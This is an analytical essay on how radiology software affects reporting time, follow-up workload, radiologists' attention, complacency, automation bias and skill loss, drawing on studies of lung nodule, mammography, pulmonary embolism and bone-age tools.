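In 2018 Matthew Brown's team at the University of California, Los Angeles, tested software that measured nodules and the aorta and filled in the draft report. Three radiologists read the same 40 scans with and without it. They were 7% to 44% faster with the software, according to Ridley's *Chest CT CAD software speeds up reporting time*. One radiologist's average time per scan fell by almost four minutes, from 8:49 to 4:57. The other two each saved 37 seconds, which was 7% for the one who took over nine minutes and about 20% for the one who took three. The software's maker helped pay for the study.

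In a later randomised study at the Medical University of South Carolina, begun in January 2021, researchers assigned 390 outpatients' scans to interpretation with or without software that marked and measured structures in the lungs, heart and bones. Three chest specialists timed themselves with a stopwatch. They averaged 328 seconds per scan with the software and 421 without it, a saving of 93 seconds or 22% (95% confidence interval 63 to 123 seconds). Imaging Technology News (2022) reports the researchers' estimate that this would free an hour a day, which would require about 39 scans a day. The specialists knew which scans came with software and that they were being timed, and either could have changed how they worked.

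In a much larger study, researchers at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam used hospital logs to compare reporting times for 39,323 chest CT examinations from the year before the hospital introduced nodule software and the year after. The adjusted median fell 14.6%, from 21.3 to 18.2 minutes. According to AuntMinnie's *AI cuts chest CT reporting time* (2026), the researchers estimated that a hospital with 20,000 to 22,000 such scans a year would save about half of a full-time radiologist's time. The estimate is plausible, since saving 3.1 minutes on each of 20,000 scans comes to about 1,030 hours.

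In *Chest CT AI Software Facilitates Nearly 15 Percent Reduction in Reporting Time* (Hall, 2026), reporting time fell by 25% for chest radiologists but only 2.6% for general radiologists. The researchers suggest that familiarity with the software and a good fit with the reader's routine matter as much as having it. They also acknowledge that use varied, so general radiologists may have used it less. Median reporting time rose by 7.1% for scans from the emergency department. Physicians usually order urgent chest scans to look for something other than nodules, so the nodules the software marked were probably an extra thing to check.

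A before-and-after study can't separate the software's effect from the effects of other changes between the two years, such as staffing or the mix of patients. One of the Erasmus results suggests that something else did change. The biggest fall, from 28.5 to 16.8 minutes, was for scans synchronised with the heartbeat. Physicians usually order these to examine the heart or the aorta, so a nodule tool seems unlikely to have saved almost 12 minutes on them. The researchers did not assess how complex the scans were or whether the reports were accurate.

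Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Impact of AI on Report-Drafting Efficiency in Chest Computed Tomography*, studied 185,044 CT reports from two Beijing hospitals that had introduced nodule software. They compared chest scans with scans of other parts of the body, which the same 74 radiologists read without the software. Drafting a chest report took 6.79 minutes before the software was introduced and 7.58 minutes afterwards, while the other reports stayed at about 7.5 minutes. On these figures, the software added 0.86 minutes per chest report (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 1.57).

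That combined figure deserves little weight, however, because the mix of hospitals changed. Before the software arrived, 79% of the chest scans came from Tsinghua Changgung Hospital, and afterwards 75% came from Beijing Anzhen Hospital. If chest reports take longer at Anzhen, the software will look slower than it is. When the hospitals are analyzed separately, Changgung's reports took 0.90 minutes longer, which could be chance, and Anzhen's took 1.37 minutes less. By the second year, Anzhen's were 2.66 minutes faster than the comparison group's trend would predict. Changgung had no second-year data, so it's unclear whether its radiologists needed more time to learn the software or it suited them less well.

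The Beijing times also leave out the review that a senior radiologist gave every report after a junior radiologist drafted it. The software could have made that review shorter or longer.

The best test of nodule software in routine use found no time saving. Hwang, Lee and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Lung Nodule Evaluation on Low-Dose Chest CT in Asymptomatic Individuals* (2026), randomised 911 people who came to a Seoul hospital for a health check-up between May and September 2025. One of ten chest radiologists read each scan, with or without software that found, classified and measured nodules.

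| Result | With software (447 people) | Without software (464 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average interpretation time | 187 seconds | 172 seconds |
| Scans with any reported nodule | 52.9% | 32.6% |
| Scans with a nodule in a category that calls for action | 16.9% | 10.3% |
| Scans with a recommended follow-up scan | 15.3% | 7.4% |

The difference in time could be due to chance (P = 0.23). The range of effects compatible with the trial, estimated from that P value, runs from about 10 seconds saved to 40 seconds lost per scan. A saving of 14.6%, as in Rotterdam, would have been about 25 seconds, so the Seoul radiologists probably did not save that much.

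Both results can be right. The 3.1 minutes saved in Rotterdam is about as long as the Seoul radiologists spent on a whole scan. Many of the Rotterdam patients came from cancer and lung clinics, whose patients often have several known nodules that radiologists must measure again and compare with earlier scans. The people scanned in Seoul had no symptoms, and radiologists had no nodule to report on most of the scans they read without the software. Software that measures quickly can save little time on such scans, and any extra nodules it finds take time to check.

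### Where the saving gets lost

Getting images to the software can take longer than the measurement. *Current State of Community-Driven Radiological AI Deployment in Medical Imaging* (Gupta, Erdal and colleagues, 2024) describes bone age software at Guy's and St Thomas', a London hospital group. Radiologists there had to forward the images by hand, which cancelled out the time the software saved.

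*Artificial intelligence in bone age assessment* (2020) reports an experiment in which each X-ray took an average of 21 seconds with software and 165 seconds with the traditional atlas. A radiologist who spends two and a half minutes finding the image, sending it and waiting for the result loses the whole 144-second saving. Among the BoneXpert users whom Thodberg and colleagues surveyed, the share who needed more than two minutes per bone age fell from 86% to 21% after installation, by the users' own estimates. A randomised trial of other bone age software measured a saving of about 40 seconds.

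*An Artificial Intelligence Algorithm Integrated into the Clinical Workflow* shows that computing can be a small part of the process. At three centres that used software to detect bleeding in the brain, the computation took a median of 18 seconds, but the whole process took between 552 and 729 seconds, mostly to transfer the images. Staff at one centre initially sent the images manually. A ten-minute delay takes none of the radiologist's time if the transfer is automatic and the result arrives before they open the scan. If it arrives later, they have to wait, go back to the scan, or sign the report without it.

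Automation can also save time by moving the result into the report. *A novel reporting workflow for automated integration of artificial intelligence results* describes a system that copies findings from chest X-ray software into a structured report. Radiologists finished reports faster with it than when they dictated free text or filled in the structured form themselves. Brown's team in Los Angeles also attributed much of its time saving to filling in the report automatically. In Seoul, the software didn't reduce interpretation time, although its results appeared in the radiologists' usual image viewer. According to Madden Yee, in *AI boosts lung nodule detection but doesn't reduce interpretation time*, Hwang's team blamed imperfect integration with the hospital's older systems and suggested that radiologists look harder at a software result when it will directly affect what happens to the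 patient.

With so many ways to lose time, it isn't surprising that the research is mixed. Wenderott and colleagues found 48 studies of imaging software in real clinical settings, 33 of which measured time. Of those 33, 22 (67%) reported a reduction. But none of the reviewers' three meta-analyses, which combined 12 of the studies, showed a significant effect.

These findings don't contradict each other. Counting the studies that found a saving gives a few seconds the same weight as hours, and only 13 of the 22 reductions were statistically significant. A meta-analysis takes the size of each effect into account, but when it combines a few studies with very different results, the average is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The meta-analyses therefore show that the saving at one hospital can't be predicted from the average of the others, not that software saves no time.

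The studies are not strong, either. The reviewers judged 40 of the 45 non-randomised studies to have a serious or critical risk of bias, and all three randomised studies to have a high risk. Seventeen studies did not explain how they obtained their times.

Savings are more consistent in segmentation, as the model would predict. In three of the studies, staff corrected the software's organ outlines instead of drawing them from scratch. Their times fell by 30%, 44% and 51%, from starting points of 25 to 40 minutes. Results for quicker tasks vary more. *Improving Early Prostate Cancer Detection Through Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 review of software for prostate MRI, includes one study in which the time fell from 170 to 66 seconds, another in which it fell from 157 to 150 seconds, and a third in which it rose from about 4.0 to 4.7 minutes.

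### Follow-up work

Reporting time ends when the radiologist signs, but a report can create more work afterwards, including for other people. In the Seoul trial, the software group had about 79 more recommendations for a follow-up scan per 1,000 people. If each of those scans took 187 seconds to interpret, radiologists would spend another four hours on them, or about 15 seconds for every original scan. Someone also has to book the appointments, run the scanner and explain to worried people why they need to come back.

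Nobody in either group was diagnosed with lung cancer during about seven months of follow-up, but that period was too short, and 911 people too few, to show that the extra nodules were harmless. In three experiments in the review of lung screening software, readers found more nodules that called for action when they used software, but the researchers also had no independent way to tell whether those nodules were cancer.

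Extra findings can be worth the work. McNulty (2026), in *AI-assisted nodule detection could boost early lung cancer diagnosis*, describes a pilot at six European hospitals that found early lung cancer in 1.6% of the patients flagged, though the hospitals combined the software with a dedicated follow-up clinic and a navigator who kept track of patients. In a Chinese programme, the share of patients with a detected nodule rose from 32.4% to 65.2%, while average reporting time fell from 30.4 to 24.1 minutes (*Integrated Implementation Strategies to Promote the Use of AI-Assisted Diagnostic Software*). This is another before-and-after comparison, and it shows how a department can report faster while sending downstream clinics twice as many patients with nodules to consider.

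In Norway's breast screening programme, two radiologists read every mammogram. Hovda and colleagues estimated that replacing one of them with software would save 3.3 radiologist-years of work annually, assuming one minute per reading. That is only 4.5% of the work radiologists do at the breast centres. A radiologist spends about an hour on each woman recalled for further tests, so one extra recall for every 60 women screened would use up the entire saving. This would raise the recall rate from 3.2% to about 4.9%. Hovda and colleagues note that trials so far suggest no rise in recalls or only a modest one.

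### What happens to the saved time

A hospital can use the time it saves to report more scans, or to employ fewer radiologists for the same number. The estimate of half a radiologist at Erasmus suggests the second use. The study's second year had 943 more examinations than its first. At 18.2 minutes each, these would take up more than a quarter of the time saved, whether or not the software contributed to the increase.

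Radiologists tend to hope for other uses of the saved time. According to AuntMinnie, Tae Iwasawa of Yokohama City University argued in an editorial on the Erasmus study for using it to write more detailed reports with more measurements. The South Carolina researchers suggested using it to talk to patients and referring physicians, teach, and do research. Neither suggestion comes with evidence that radiologists use the time this way. Wenderott and colleagues found only three studies that calculated what the saved time meant for workload.

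Automation saves time about three minutes at a time, so it is less likely to lead to patient contact than these proposals imply. Three minutes is enough to start on the next scan but seldom enough to phone a patient. A department that wants its radiologists to spend an hour a day with patients would have to reserve that hour in the schedule and accept that the queue will grow.

Some of the saved time may also come from less careful checking. In the model, this saves time just as surely as better software does, and measuring time alone can't distinguish the two. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, Sridharan, Png and colleagues (2026) had eight radiologists in Singapore report 1,054 chest X-rays without software and then, after a four-week break, report the same images with it. The software sorted the queue and offered findings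 for the radiologists to accept or reject. The median time to complete a report fell from 2 minutes to 32 seconds.

Part of that fall may come from the study design, since all the radiologists used the software second, on images they had already seen. They did not accept every suggestion, and removed at least one suggested finding from 46.7% of the X-rays. But the median time for X-rays that the software classed as normal was 12 seconds. An experienced radiologist can read a normal chest X-ray quickly, but the log would look the same if they had only glanced at the word "normal" and signed.

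## How automation changes what physicians attend to

Software that measures an organ can change where a radiologist's attention goes in three ways, and arguments about automation often run them together.

A radiologist opens a kidney scan and finds that software has already outlined the kidneys and measured their volume as 896 mL. If the radiologist uses the effort saved on tracing to examine the rest of the scan, such as the liver or the bottom of the lungs, the software has *freed* attention. If the bright outline makes them look longer at the kidneys and less at everything else, the software has *drawn* attention. If they hardly look at the kidneys because they know the outline is usually right, they have *withdrawn* attention from them.

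Parikh and Lexa (2026), in *Radiologist burnout*, found little evidence that software lightens radiologists' load, although manufacturers often promise that it will relieve them of repetitive work. They describe two Chinese surveys with opposite results. In one, of 6,726 radiologists, the burnout rate was 40.9% among those who used AI and 38.6% among those who didn't. In the other, radiologists who had used AI for longer reported less burnout. Surveys like these can't establish causation, and burnout is only an indirect measure of what radiologists attend to. Parikh and Lexa also point out that software can take up attention, because some radiologists now add a statement to the report explaining why they disagree with a false mark.

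### Why rare errors are hard to watch for

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating an industrial plant can enlarge the problems with its human operators instead of removing them. Engineers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the machinery and step in when it fails. *Ironies of automation* (2020), a commentary on her paper, quotes her summary of experiments showing that even a highly motivated person can't maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Bainbridge concluded that an automatic alarm would have to do the monitoring, and then asked who would notice if the alarm failed. The same question applies to a hospital where physicians review only flagged cases.

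She also noted that an operator who takes over suddenly has to act on very little information, because operators need time to build a working picture of the plant. A radiologist who has read only the automated measurement is in a similar position when someone questions it.

The half-hour limit doesn't carry over directly to radiology, because the volunteers in those experiments watched a display on which almost nothing happened, whereas a radiologist makes decisions on every scan. *Complacency*, which means checking an automated system less closely because it has usually been right, describes the risk better. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the research and found that complacency occurs when people do several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. It affects experts as well as novices,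 and simple practice doesn't eliminate it. A radiologist who has to check a kidney volume while examining the liver, looking up earlier reports and answering the phone is working under these conditions.

Suppose the software makes a gross error on one kidney scan in 50, and a radiologist reports four such scans a week. The radiologist will see a gross error about once every three months. Each careful check in between takes a minute or more and finds nothing. If the radiologist stops checking, nothing seems to go wrong, because an incorrect volume usually looks as plausible as a correct one. The radiologist therefore sees little evidence that checking is worth the time.

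Complacency differs from *automation bias*, which means following an automated result when the available evidence shows it is wrong. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues connect automation bias with incorrect advice and complacency with missing advice. A kidney volume 40% too low is incorrect advice, and a lung nodule the software fails to mark is missing advice. The distinction is useful, but the two can overlap, since a radiologist may accept the low volume because they never looked at the outline.

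People also miss rare things even when they are looking for them. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and it matters in breast screening, where well under 1% of women have cancer. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, accurate computer marks reduce the effect, but people come to rely on the marks and miss more cancers when the marks are inaccurate. The marks help radiologists find cancers, but radiologists must still watch for the cancers the software misses, which are even rarer.

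### What measuring by hand also does

Measuring by hand can lead a person to notice things that the measurement itself doesn't record. Someone who traces a kidney follows its whole edge, slice by slice, and has a good chance of noticing a solid lump among the cysts, or a cyst that belongs to the liver. A radiologist who places callipers across a lung nodule has to decide where the nodule ends, and so sees whether it touches the lining of the lung and whether its edge is smooth or spiky. A spiky edge makes cancer more likely.

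Automation may therefore remove an inspection that nobody had listed as a task. How much a hospital loses depends on who did the measuring. In Sheffield, analysts traced the kidneys, so the radiologists never had this close look. At a hospital that never measured kidney volume, software could add an inspection, because a radiologist who checks the outline has to go through slices they might otherwise have passed quickly. Measuring by hand also diverts attention, because a radiologist who is adjusting callipers on one nodule isn't searching the rest of the lungs.

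For a direct test, researchers could have radiologists measure lesions by hand on some scans and accept software measurements on others, then count how often the radiologists mentioned a spiky edge or an abnormality next to the lesion. The eye-tracking and skill studies that follow compare how well readers *find* lesions with and without software, so they neither support nor refute the idea that measuring by hand protects against oversights.

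### Where readers look when software marks the image

An eye tracker records where a person's eyes point. Researchers use it to count *fixations*, the brief pauses in which the eye takes in detail, and to work out how much of an image lay close to a fixation.

Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, tracked the eye movements of 12 breast radiologists as they read mammograms (breast X-rays) from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. The radiologists read them with and without software that scored suspicious regions from 1 to 100. With the software, their fixations covered 9.5% of the breast instead of 11.1%, and they looked at the area of the cancer for 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4. Reading time stayed at about 30 seconds, so the software seems to have redirected the radiologists' attention without freeing any.

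The radiologists also became more accurate. The area under the curve, a score on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.93 to 0.97. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) quotes the researchers as saying that radiologists examined the images "less comprehensively" with the software's help. According to RSNA, the North American radiology society, readers seemed to adjust their reading to the software's level of suspicion. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* describes one radiologist whose coverage fell from 12.3% to 9.2% on the mammogram of a woman without cancer. Searching less of the breast is reasonable if the software points to the right places, but it would be dangerous if the software gave a low score to a woman with cancer, because the radiologist would then search less of a breast that needed a thorough search.

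Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested what happens when the software misses a cancer. Ten readers from the British NHS screening programme read 60 mammograms without software and, six weeks later, the same 60 with it. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the software had missed. The median reader found 71% of these (10 of 14) without the software and 39% (between 5 and 6) with it.

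The readers' eye movements changed much less than their decisions. When the software missed a cancer, their fixation rate was about 6% lower with the software than without it (0.44 per second compared with 0.47), while detection fell by almost half. The rate doesn't show whether anyone looked at the cancer itself, but such a small change suggests that much of the harm came from how readers judged what they saw. A reader can look straight at a faint abnormality and decide it is normal because the software didn't mark it.

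Another result supports this interpretation, though not conclusively. On 14 mammograms where the software marked healthy tissue, readers correctly cleared 39% with the software and 21% without it. If they had obeyed the marks, they would have done worse with the software. The readers may have dismissed the false marks and also dropped their own suspicions about unmarked areas. Or they may have become more reluctant to recall anyone at the second reading, which was always the one with the software. Either change would also make them miss more unmarked cancers. The software was wrong on 28 of the 60 mammograms, far more often than in routine screening, so the size of the fall in detection doesn't carry over to practice.

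Dealing with marks also takes time. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that median reading time in this experiment rose from 25 seconds for mammograms without marks to 34 seconds for those with four or more.

On chest X-rays, by contrast, computer marks led radiologists to search more of the lungs. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists read 180 X-rays with boxes around suspected nodules, then read them again without the boxes at least two weeks later. When a nodule was correctly marked, they looked at it 1.3 seconds sooner with the boxes than without, but they spent 4.9 seconds longer on the whole image and their gaze covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs.

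One possible reason is that Matsumoto and colleagues told the radiologists that the boxes would be right only about 80% of the time, which gave them grounds to keep looking. The order of the sessions may also have contributed, because the radiologists always read without boxes second, when the images were familiar and a quicker search might have been enough. The two coverage figures also aren't directly comparable, because Gommers and colleagues counted the area around fixations, while Matsumoto and colleagues counted every part of the lung that the gaze crossed.

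The wider search didn't keep every radiologist from missing nodules that the boxes didn't mark. Twelve of the X-rays had a nodule but no box. One radiologist found 8 of these nodules in the session without boxes but only 2 in the session with them. The other two did slightly better with boxes, finding 8 instead of 7 and 7 instead of 5. Together, the three found 17 of 36 with boxes and 20 of 36 without, a small difference despite the first radiologist's large drop. That radiologist was also the fastest and searched the least of the lungs in both sessions. With three readers and 12 X-rays, this evidence is anecdotal, but a department that monitors only its average could overlook a radiologist like this one.

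These experiments show how readers can go wrong, but not whether the software does more good than harm. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the best evidence on that question, a Swedish randomised trial of breast screening called MASAI. Among about 106,000 women, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 with software and 5.0 with the usual reading by two radiologists. Cancers diagnosed between screening rounds, some of which readers had missed, were no more common with the software (1.55 per 1,000 compared with 1.76). The software's marks seem to have helped readers find at least as many cancers as they overlooked because a mark was missing. A missed cancer eventually causes symptoms, but an error by measurement software, such as an incorrect kidney volume, may never be discovered.

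### Pulmonary embolism software in routine use

Reading experiments are too short to show how trust develops over years. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed 389 radiologists who signed 117,063 CT scans at one hospital system between 2012 and 2024. The patients had a suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. Eight sites introduced software for these scans between August 2019 and July 2022. The software flags scans that seem to show a clot, displays the suspicious slice and moves the scan up the queue, but it doesn't measure anything.

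Radiologists rejected 30% of the flags in the first year and 12% in the second, after which the rate roughly levelled off. They diagnosed an embolism in 2 to 3% of the scans the software didn't flag, and this share barely changed. About 15% of the embolisms they diagnosed were on these scans, so they hadn't stopped searching them. The study can't show how many embolisms both the software and the radiologist missed.

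Radiologists may have rejected fewer flags because they learned from their patients' outcomes that the flags were usually right, because they became complacent and accepted flags with little checking, or because the software improved and fewer flags deserved rejection. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say that the interface improved but the core function stayed the same, which makes better software a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out. They add that hospitals may have encouraged agreement because they were concerned about liability.

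To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know which flags were right. An independent panel could reread a sample of flagged scans from each year without seeing the flag or the original report, and each explanation predicts a different result.

| Explanation | Share of flags that are wrong | Share of correct flags that radiologists reject | Share of wrong flags that radiologists accept |
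|---|---|---|---|
| Justified trust | Steady | Falls | Steady or falls |
| Complacency | Steady | Falls | Rises |
| Better software | Falls | Steady | Steady |

Running the old and new versions of the software on the same stored scans would show directly whether it had changed. Comparing yearly diagnosis rates would take less work but give less direct evidence. The software flagged 10.7% of scans, so if its flags stayed the same, a fall in rejections from 30% to 12% should have added about 1.9 diagnoses per 100 scans. The average diagnosis rate hardly moved, from 10.1% before the software to 10.3% afterwards. But each average covers several years, and the monthly rate varied between 7% and 14%, so a rise of that size could easily have gone unnoticed.

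The hospital's logs are only indirect evidence of how closely radiologists looked. The typical radiologist moved the pointer over the software's key image for about a third of the flags. Those who did this least (8% of flags) and those who did it most (45%) both accepted 81% of flags, while a group in between (26%) accepted 91%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the least engaged radiologists ignored the alerts and the most engaged found reasons to reject them. However, a radiologist can examine every slice without touching the alert. For the typical radiologist, 99.7% of alerts arrived after they had opened the scan, so the software mostly acted as a second opinion on a reading that was under way.

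Repeat scans don't settle whether the radiologist or the software was right. Among patients who were scanned again within 30 days after the radiologist rejected the software's flag, both the radiologist and the software found a clot in 31%. But those clots may have formed after the first scan, and the published percentages are consistent with a group of only 26 patients. When only the radiologist had diagnosed a clot, neither found one in 54% of repeat scans. The first diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have worked.

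The average number of these scans per radiologist rose from 5.3 to 10.4 a month. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the software may have made the work more efficient, though they also mention changes in staffing. Staffing could explain much of the rise, since the number of radiologists signing these scans fell from 309 to 187 between the two periods. Ten scans a month is a small part of a radiologist's work, so the figure is weak evidence about total workload. The average time from ordering a scan to diagnosis stayed near 3.6 hours, but that includes waiting.

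The paper's summary reports no change in mortality, but its unadjusted figures show that deaths within 30 days rose from 4.34% to 5.13% of patients, a difference about five times its standard error. Deaths within a year stayed near 12%. The software may not have caused the rise, since the later period included the COVID-19 pandemic and the share of scans from emergency departments grew from 56% to 75%, so the patients may well have been sicker. But these figures also can't show that accepting more flags was safe. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues plan to use the staggered introduction of the software to estimate its effect on patients.

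### Loss of skill

Complacency causes harm while the software is running. Radiologists who rely on software may also do worse without it, for instance when the system is down.

*Shifts in Pulmonary Nodule Detection After Stopping AI Assistance*, a 2026 study, compared three readings of the same 980 chest CT scans by three senior radiologists. They had first reported the scans before using nodule software. After using it routinely for about 26 months, they stopped and reread their own scans, then read them all again three months later.

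| Phase | Conditions | Scans with a reported nodule |
|---|---|---|
| I | Original clinical reports, before any use of the software | 37.8% |
| II | Images alone, just after giving up the software | 26.5% |
| III | Images alone, after three months without the software | 43.2% |

Nodules of 5 mm or less account for most of the differences. Nodules this small are seldom cancer, and nobody independently established which of them were real. The drop in phase II could mean that the radiologists missed nodules or that they stopped reporting trivial spots.

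The original reports are a poor baseline because the radiologists wrote them for real patients and presumably knew why each patient needed the scan, whereas the rereadings used the images alone and affected nobody's care. Comparing phases II and III is fairer because the conditions were the same, but by phase III the radiologists were reading the scans for the third time and knew they had given up the software for a study. A control group that reread scans on the same schedule without ever using the software would have shown how much of the change came from practice.

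The radiologists recovered and passed their starting level in three months, which would be a short time to relearn how to recognise small nodules. The results fit a temporary habit, such as leaving the smallest nodules to the software, better than a lost skill. That habit would still matter to a patient whose scan falls in the first weeks after the software stops working.

Sánchez searched the medical literature in July and August 2026 and found direct evidence of lost skill only in colonoscopy. At four Polish centres, 19 experienced endoscopists found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before software was introduced, and in 22.4% of those they did without it in the three months afterwards. The two periods involved different patients, and the endoscopists may have used the software more on some kinds of patient than others. As Sánchez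 says, the study is an early signal and doesn't show that any loss is lasting.

Both studies are about finding abnormalities, but the physician's check on a measurement depends on a different skill, judging whether the measurement is right. A radiologist who has never traced a polycystic kidney may not notice that the software's outline includes a liver cyst. Radiologists who learned by tracing can draw on that experience for years, but trainees who start with automatic outlines may never acquire it. Paola Clauser, a radiologist at the Medical University of Vienna quoted in AuntMinnie, asks for particular care in preparing residents and young radiologists. Bainbridge saw the same difficulty in industry, where automated plants relied on operators who had once run them by hand, experience that later operators would not have.

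## What happens when the automated result is wrong

A radiologist's skill in judging a measurement matters most when the software gets it wrong. Suppose software rates the bone age on a child's hand X-ray at 11 years, but the bones match the atlas image for 10. The radiologist might sign off on the number even though it is too high.

| What the radiologist does | Name |
|---|---|
| Sees that the 10-year image fits better, but signs 11 because the software gave that answer | Automation bias |
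| Sees the 11 first, looks only at atlas images close to it, and settles on 10½ | Anchoring |
| Signs 11 without looking, because the software is usually right | Complacency |
| Can't decide between 10 and 11, knows that the software is usually more accurate, and signs 11 | Reasonable reliance |

In measurement, *anchoring* means estimating too close to a number seen beforehand, whether it came from a machine or a person. Radiologists also use the word for sticking to an early diagnosis, as in *Why we still miss breast cancers*. Reliance on the software is reasonable when it matches how accurate the software has proved to be, even though it will sometimes lead to a wrong report.

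The signed report doesn't show which of the four happened. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) define over-reliance as agreeing with software after little or no thought, and under-reliance as disagreeing with it after little or no thought. By that definition, a radiologist can over-rely on a correct result. Researchers can seldom observe how much thought someone gives a result, so most experiments count how often people accept wrong ones.

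### How much weight the number gets

When the result is a number, a radiologist doesn't have to accept or reject it outright. They can settle somewhere between the software's estimate and their own:

final value = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × automated estimate

The weight w that the radiologist gives the software's estimate is 0 if they ignore it and 1 if they copy it. The error in the final result is the weighted average of the two estimates' errors. If the radiologist's own estimate is 4 months too high and the software's is 10 months too high, a weight of 0.5 gives a result 7 months too high. If the radiologist's estimate is instead 4 months too low, the errors partly cancel and the result is 3 months too high.

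The best weight depends on how accurate each of them usually is. If neither tends to err in one direction and their errors are unrelated, the weight that gives the smallest typical error is:

w = (own typical error)² ÷ [(own typical error)² + (software's typical error)²]

A radiologist who is typically off by 8 months, using software that is typically off by 6, should give the software's estimate a weight of 8² ÷ (8² + 6²) = 0.64. The combined estimate will typically be off by 4.8 months, which is better than either alone. A radiologist who moves well over halfway towards the software's number may therefore be using it sensibly.

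However, that weight is right only on average. If the software is 25 months too high on an X-ray and the radiologist's own estimate is correct, using that weight produces an error of 16 months. Automation bias means keeping the weight high even when the image shows that the software is wrong. With complacency, the radiologist makes no estimate, so the weight is 1. Anchoring is harder to fit into the model because the software's number changes the radiologist's own estimate before they weigh the two. A radiologist who has seen the software's 11 may arrive at 10½ and believe they ignored the software.

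### The bone age trial

A randomised trial led by David Eng of Stanford University tested automated bone-age estimates in routine work. In 2018 and 2019, 93 radiologists at six US centres rated bone age on 1,531 examinations, 792 with the software's estimate and 739 without it. Those who saw the estimate could accept or change it. According to the trial's registration, *Validation of an Artificial Intelligence-based Algorithm for Skeletal Age Assessment*, the researchers trained them to recognise the number as the software's. The researchers measured error as the difference between the bone age in each signed report and the average reading of four experts who worked without software. Ridley (2021) reports the results in *AI aids assessment of skeletal age on radiographs*.

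| Result | With software | Without software |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error | 5.36 months | 5.95 months |
| Errors above 12 months | 9.3% | 13.0% |
| Errors above 24 months | 0.5% | 1.8% |
| Median interpretation time | 102 seconds | 142 seconds |

All four differences were statistically significant. The software reduced the mean error by only about 18 days, which the radiologist David Rubin, in an editorial on the trial, thought unlikely to matter to patients. The fall in large errors is more impressive. About 13 reports were more than two years off without the software and about 4 with it, and an error of that size can hide a growth disorder or suggest one that isn't there.

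The software therefore seems to have prevented more large errors than it caused. This doesn't show that radiologists noticed when it was wrong, because a radiologist who moved their own measurement halfway towards the software's every time, whether it was right or wrong, would also have reduced their worst errors.

Accuracy improved at five of the six centres and fell at the sixth, according to Radiology Business' *AI improves radiologists' skeletal-age assessment accuracy while reducing interpretation times*. Ridley reports that radiologists at the sixth centre were better at rating bone age than their colleagues elsewhere, but more often changed accurate software values for the worse. They may have had good reason to trust their own judgement but relied on it too much.

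That explains why the centre missed much of the benefit, but under the weighting model it probably can't fully explain why accuracy fell. If the software is exactly right and the radiologist's own estimate is 8 months too high, any weighted average of the two is off by at most 8 months. Something else must have contributed to the drop. The radiologists may have followed some of the software's wrong values, or looked less carefully because a number was already there. The drop could also be due to chance, since an average centre had only about 130 examinations in each group. Better radiologists also gain less from a correct number and lose more when a wrong one draws them away from a good estimate.

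Ridley also gives the figures for two children in the control group. Their radiologists never saw the software's estimate, so one can calculate what would have happened if the radiologists had given that estimate a weight of 0.5.

| | Boy aged 140 months | Girl aged 76 months |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | 100.5 months | 41 months |
| Radiologist alone | 105 months | 69 months |
| Software | 126 months | 46 months |
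| Radiologist and software, w = 0.5 | 115.5 months | 57.5 months |
| Error of radiologist alone | 4.5 months | 28 months |
| Error with w = 0.5 | 15 months | 16.5 months |

For the boy, using the software would have more than tripled the radiologist's error. The panel judged his bones to be 39.5 months behind his age, but the combined estimate was only 24.5 months. For the girl, using the software would have reduced the radiologist's error by 11.5 months. The radiologist judged her bones to be 7 months behind her age, while the panel judged them to be 35 months behind.

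A radiologist would have had trouble telling these cases apart, because the software's reading differed from the radiologist's by a similar amount in each, 21 months for the boy and 23 months for the girl. A gap that large suggests that at least one reading is badly wrong, but it doesn't show which. Averaging the two readings leaves an error of at least 15 months in both cases and hides the disagreement from the report's readers. The radiologist would do better to look at the X-ray again or ask a colleague.

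### When agreeing is the right choice

Chang, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence algorithm improves radiologists' bone age assessment accuracy*, looked more directly at how readily radiologists agree with an automated measurement. Six radiologists in Taiwan rated the same 200 hand X-rays with and without software, in sessions a month apart. They also recorded whether they agreed with each of the software's estimates, and disagreed with about a fifth of them, most often for children aged eight or under.

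The mean error fell from 0.74 years without the software to 0.46 years with it. In the individual results, the share of readings more than a year off fell from 25% to 8.4%, although the paper's discussion gives higher figures for both. Chang and colleagues counted 16.8% of readings as better by a year or more with the software and 2.3% as worse.

The software alone had a mean error of 0.26 years, so the radiologists would have done better still by copying it. One of the two junior radiologists came close to doing so, disagreeing with the software least often, and their mean error fell from 0.79 to 0.30 years, the best result of the six. The software was much more accurate than the junior radiologists, so agreeing with it was usually the right choice, although Chang and colleagues interpret the junior radiologists' willingness to agree as automation bias.

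The radiologist who was most accurate without the software gained the least from it and accounted for 12 of the 28 readings that got worse. That resembles what happened at the sixth centre in Eng's trial. But some of the 28 may reflect ordinary inconsistency, because people rarely give exactly the same answer when they rate an X-ray twice.

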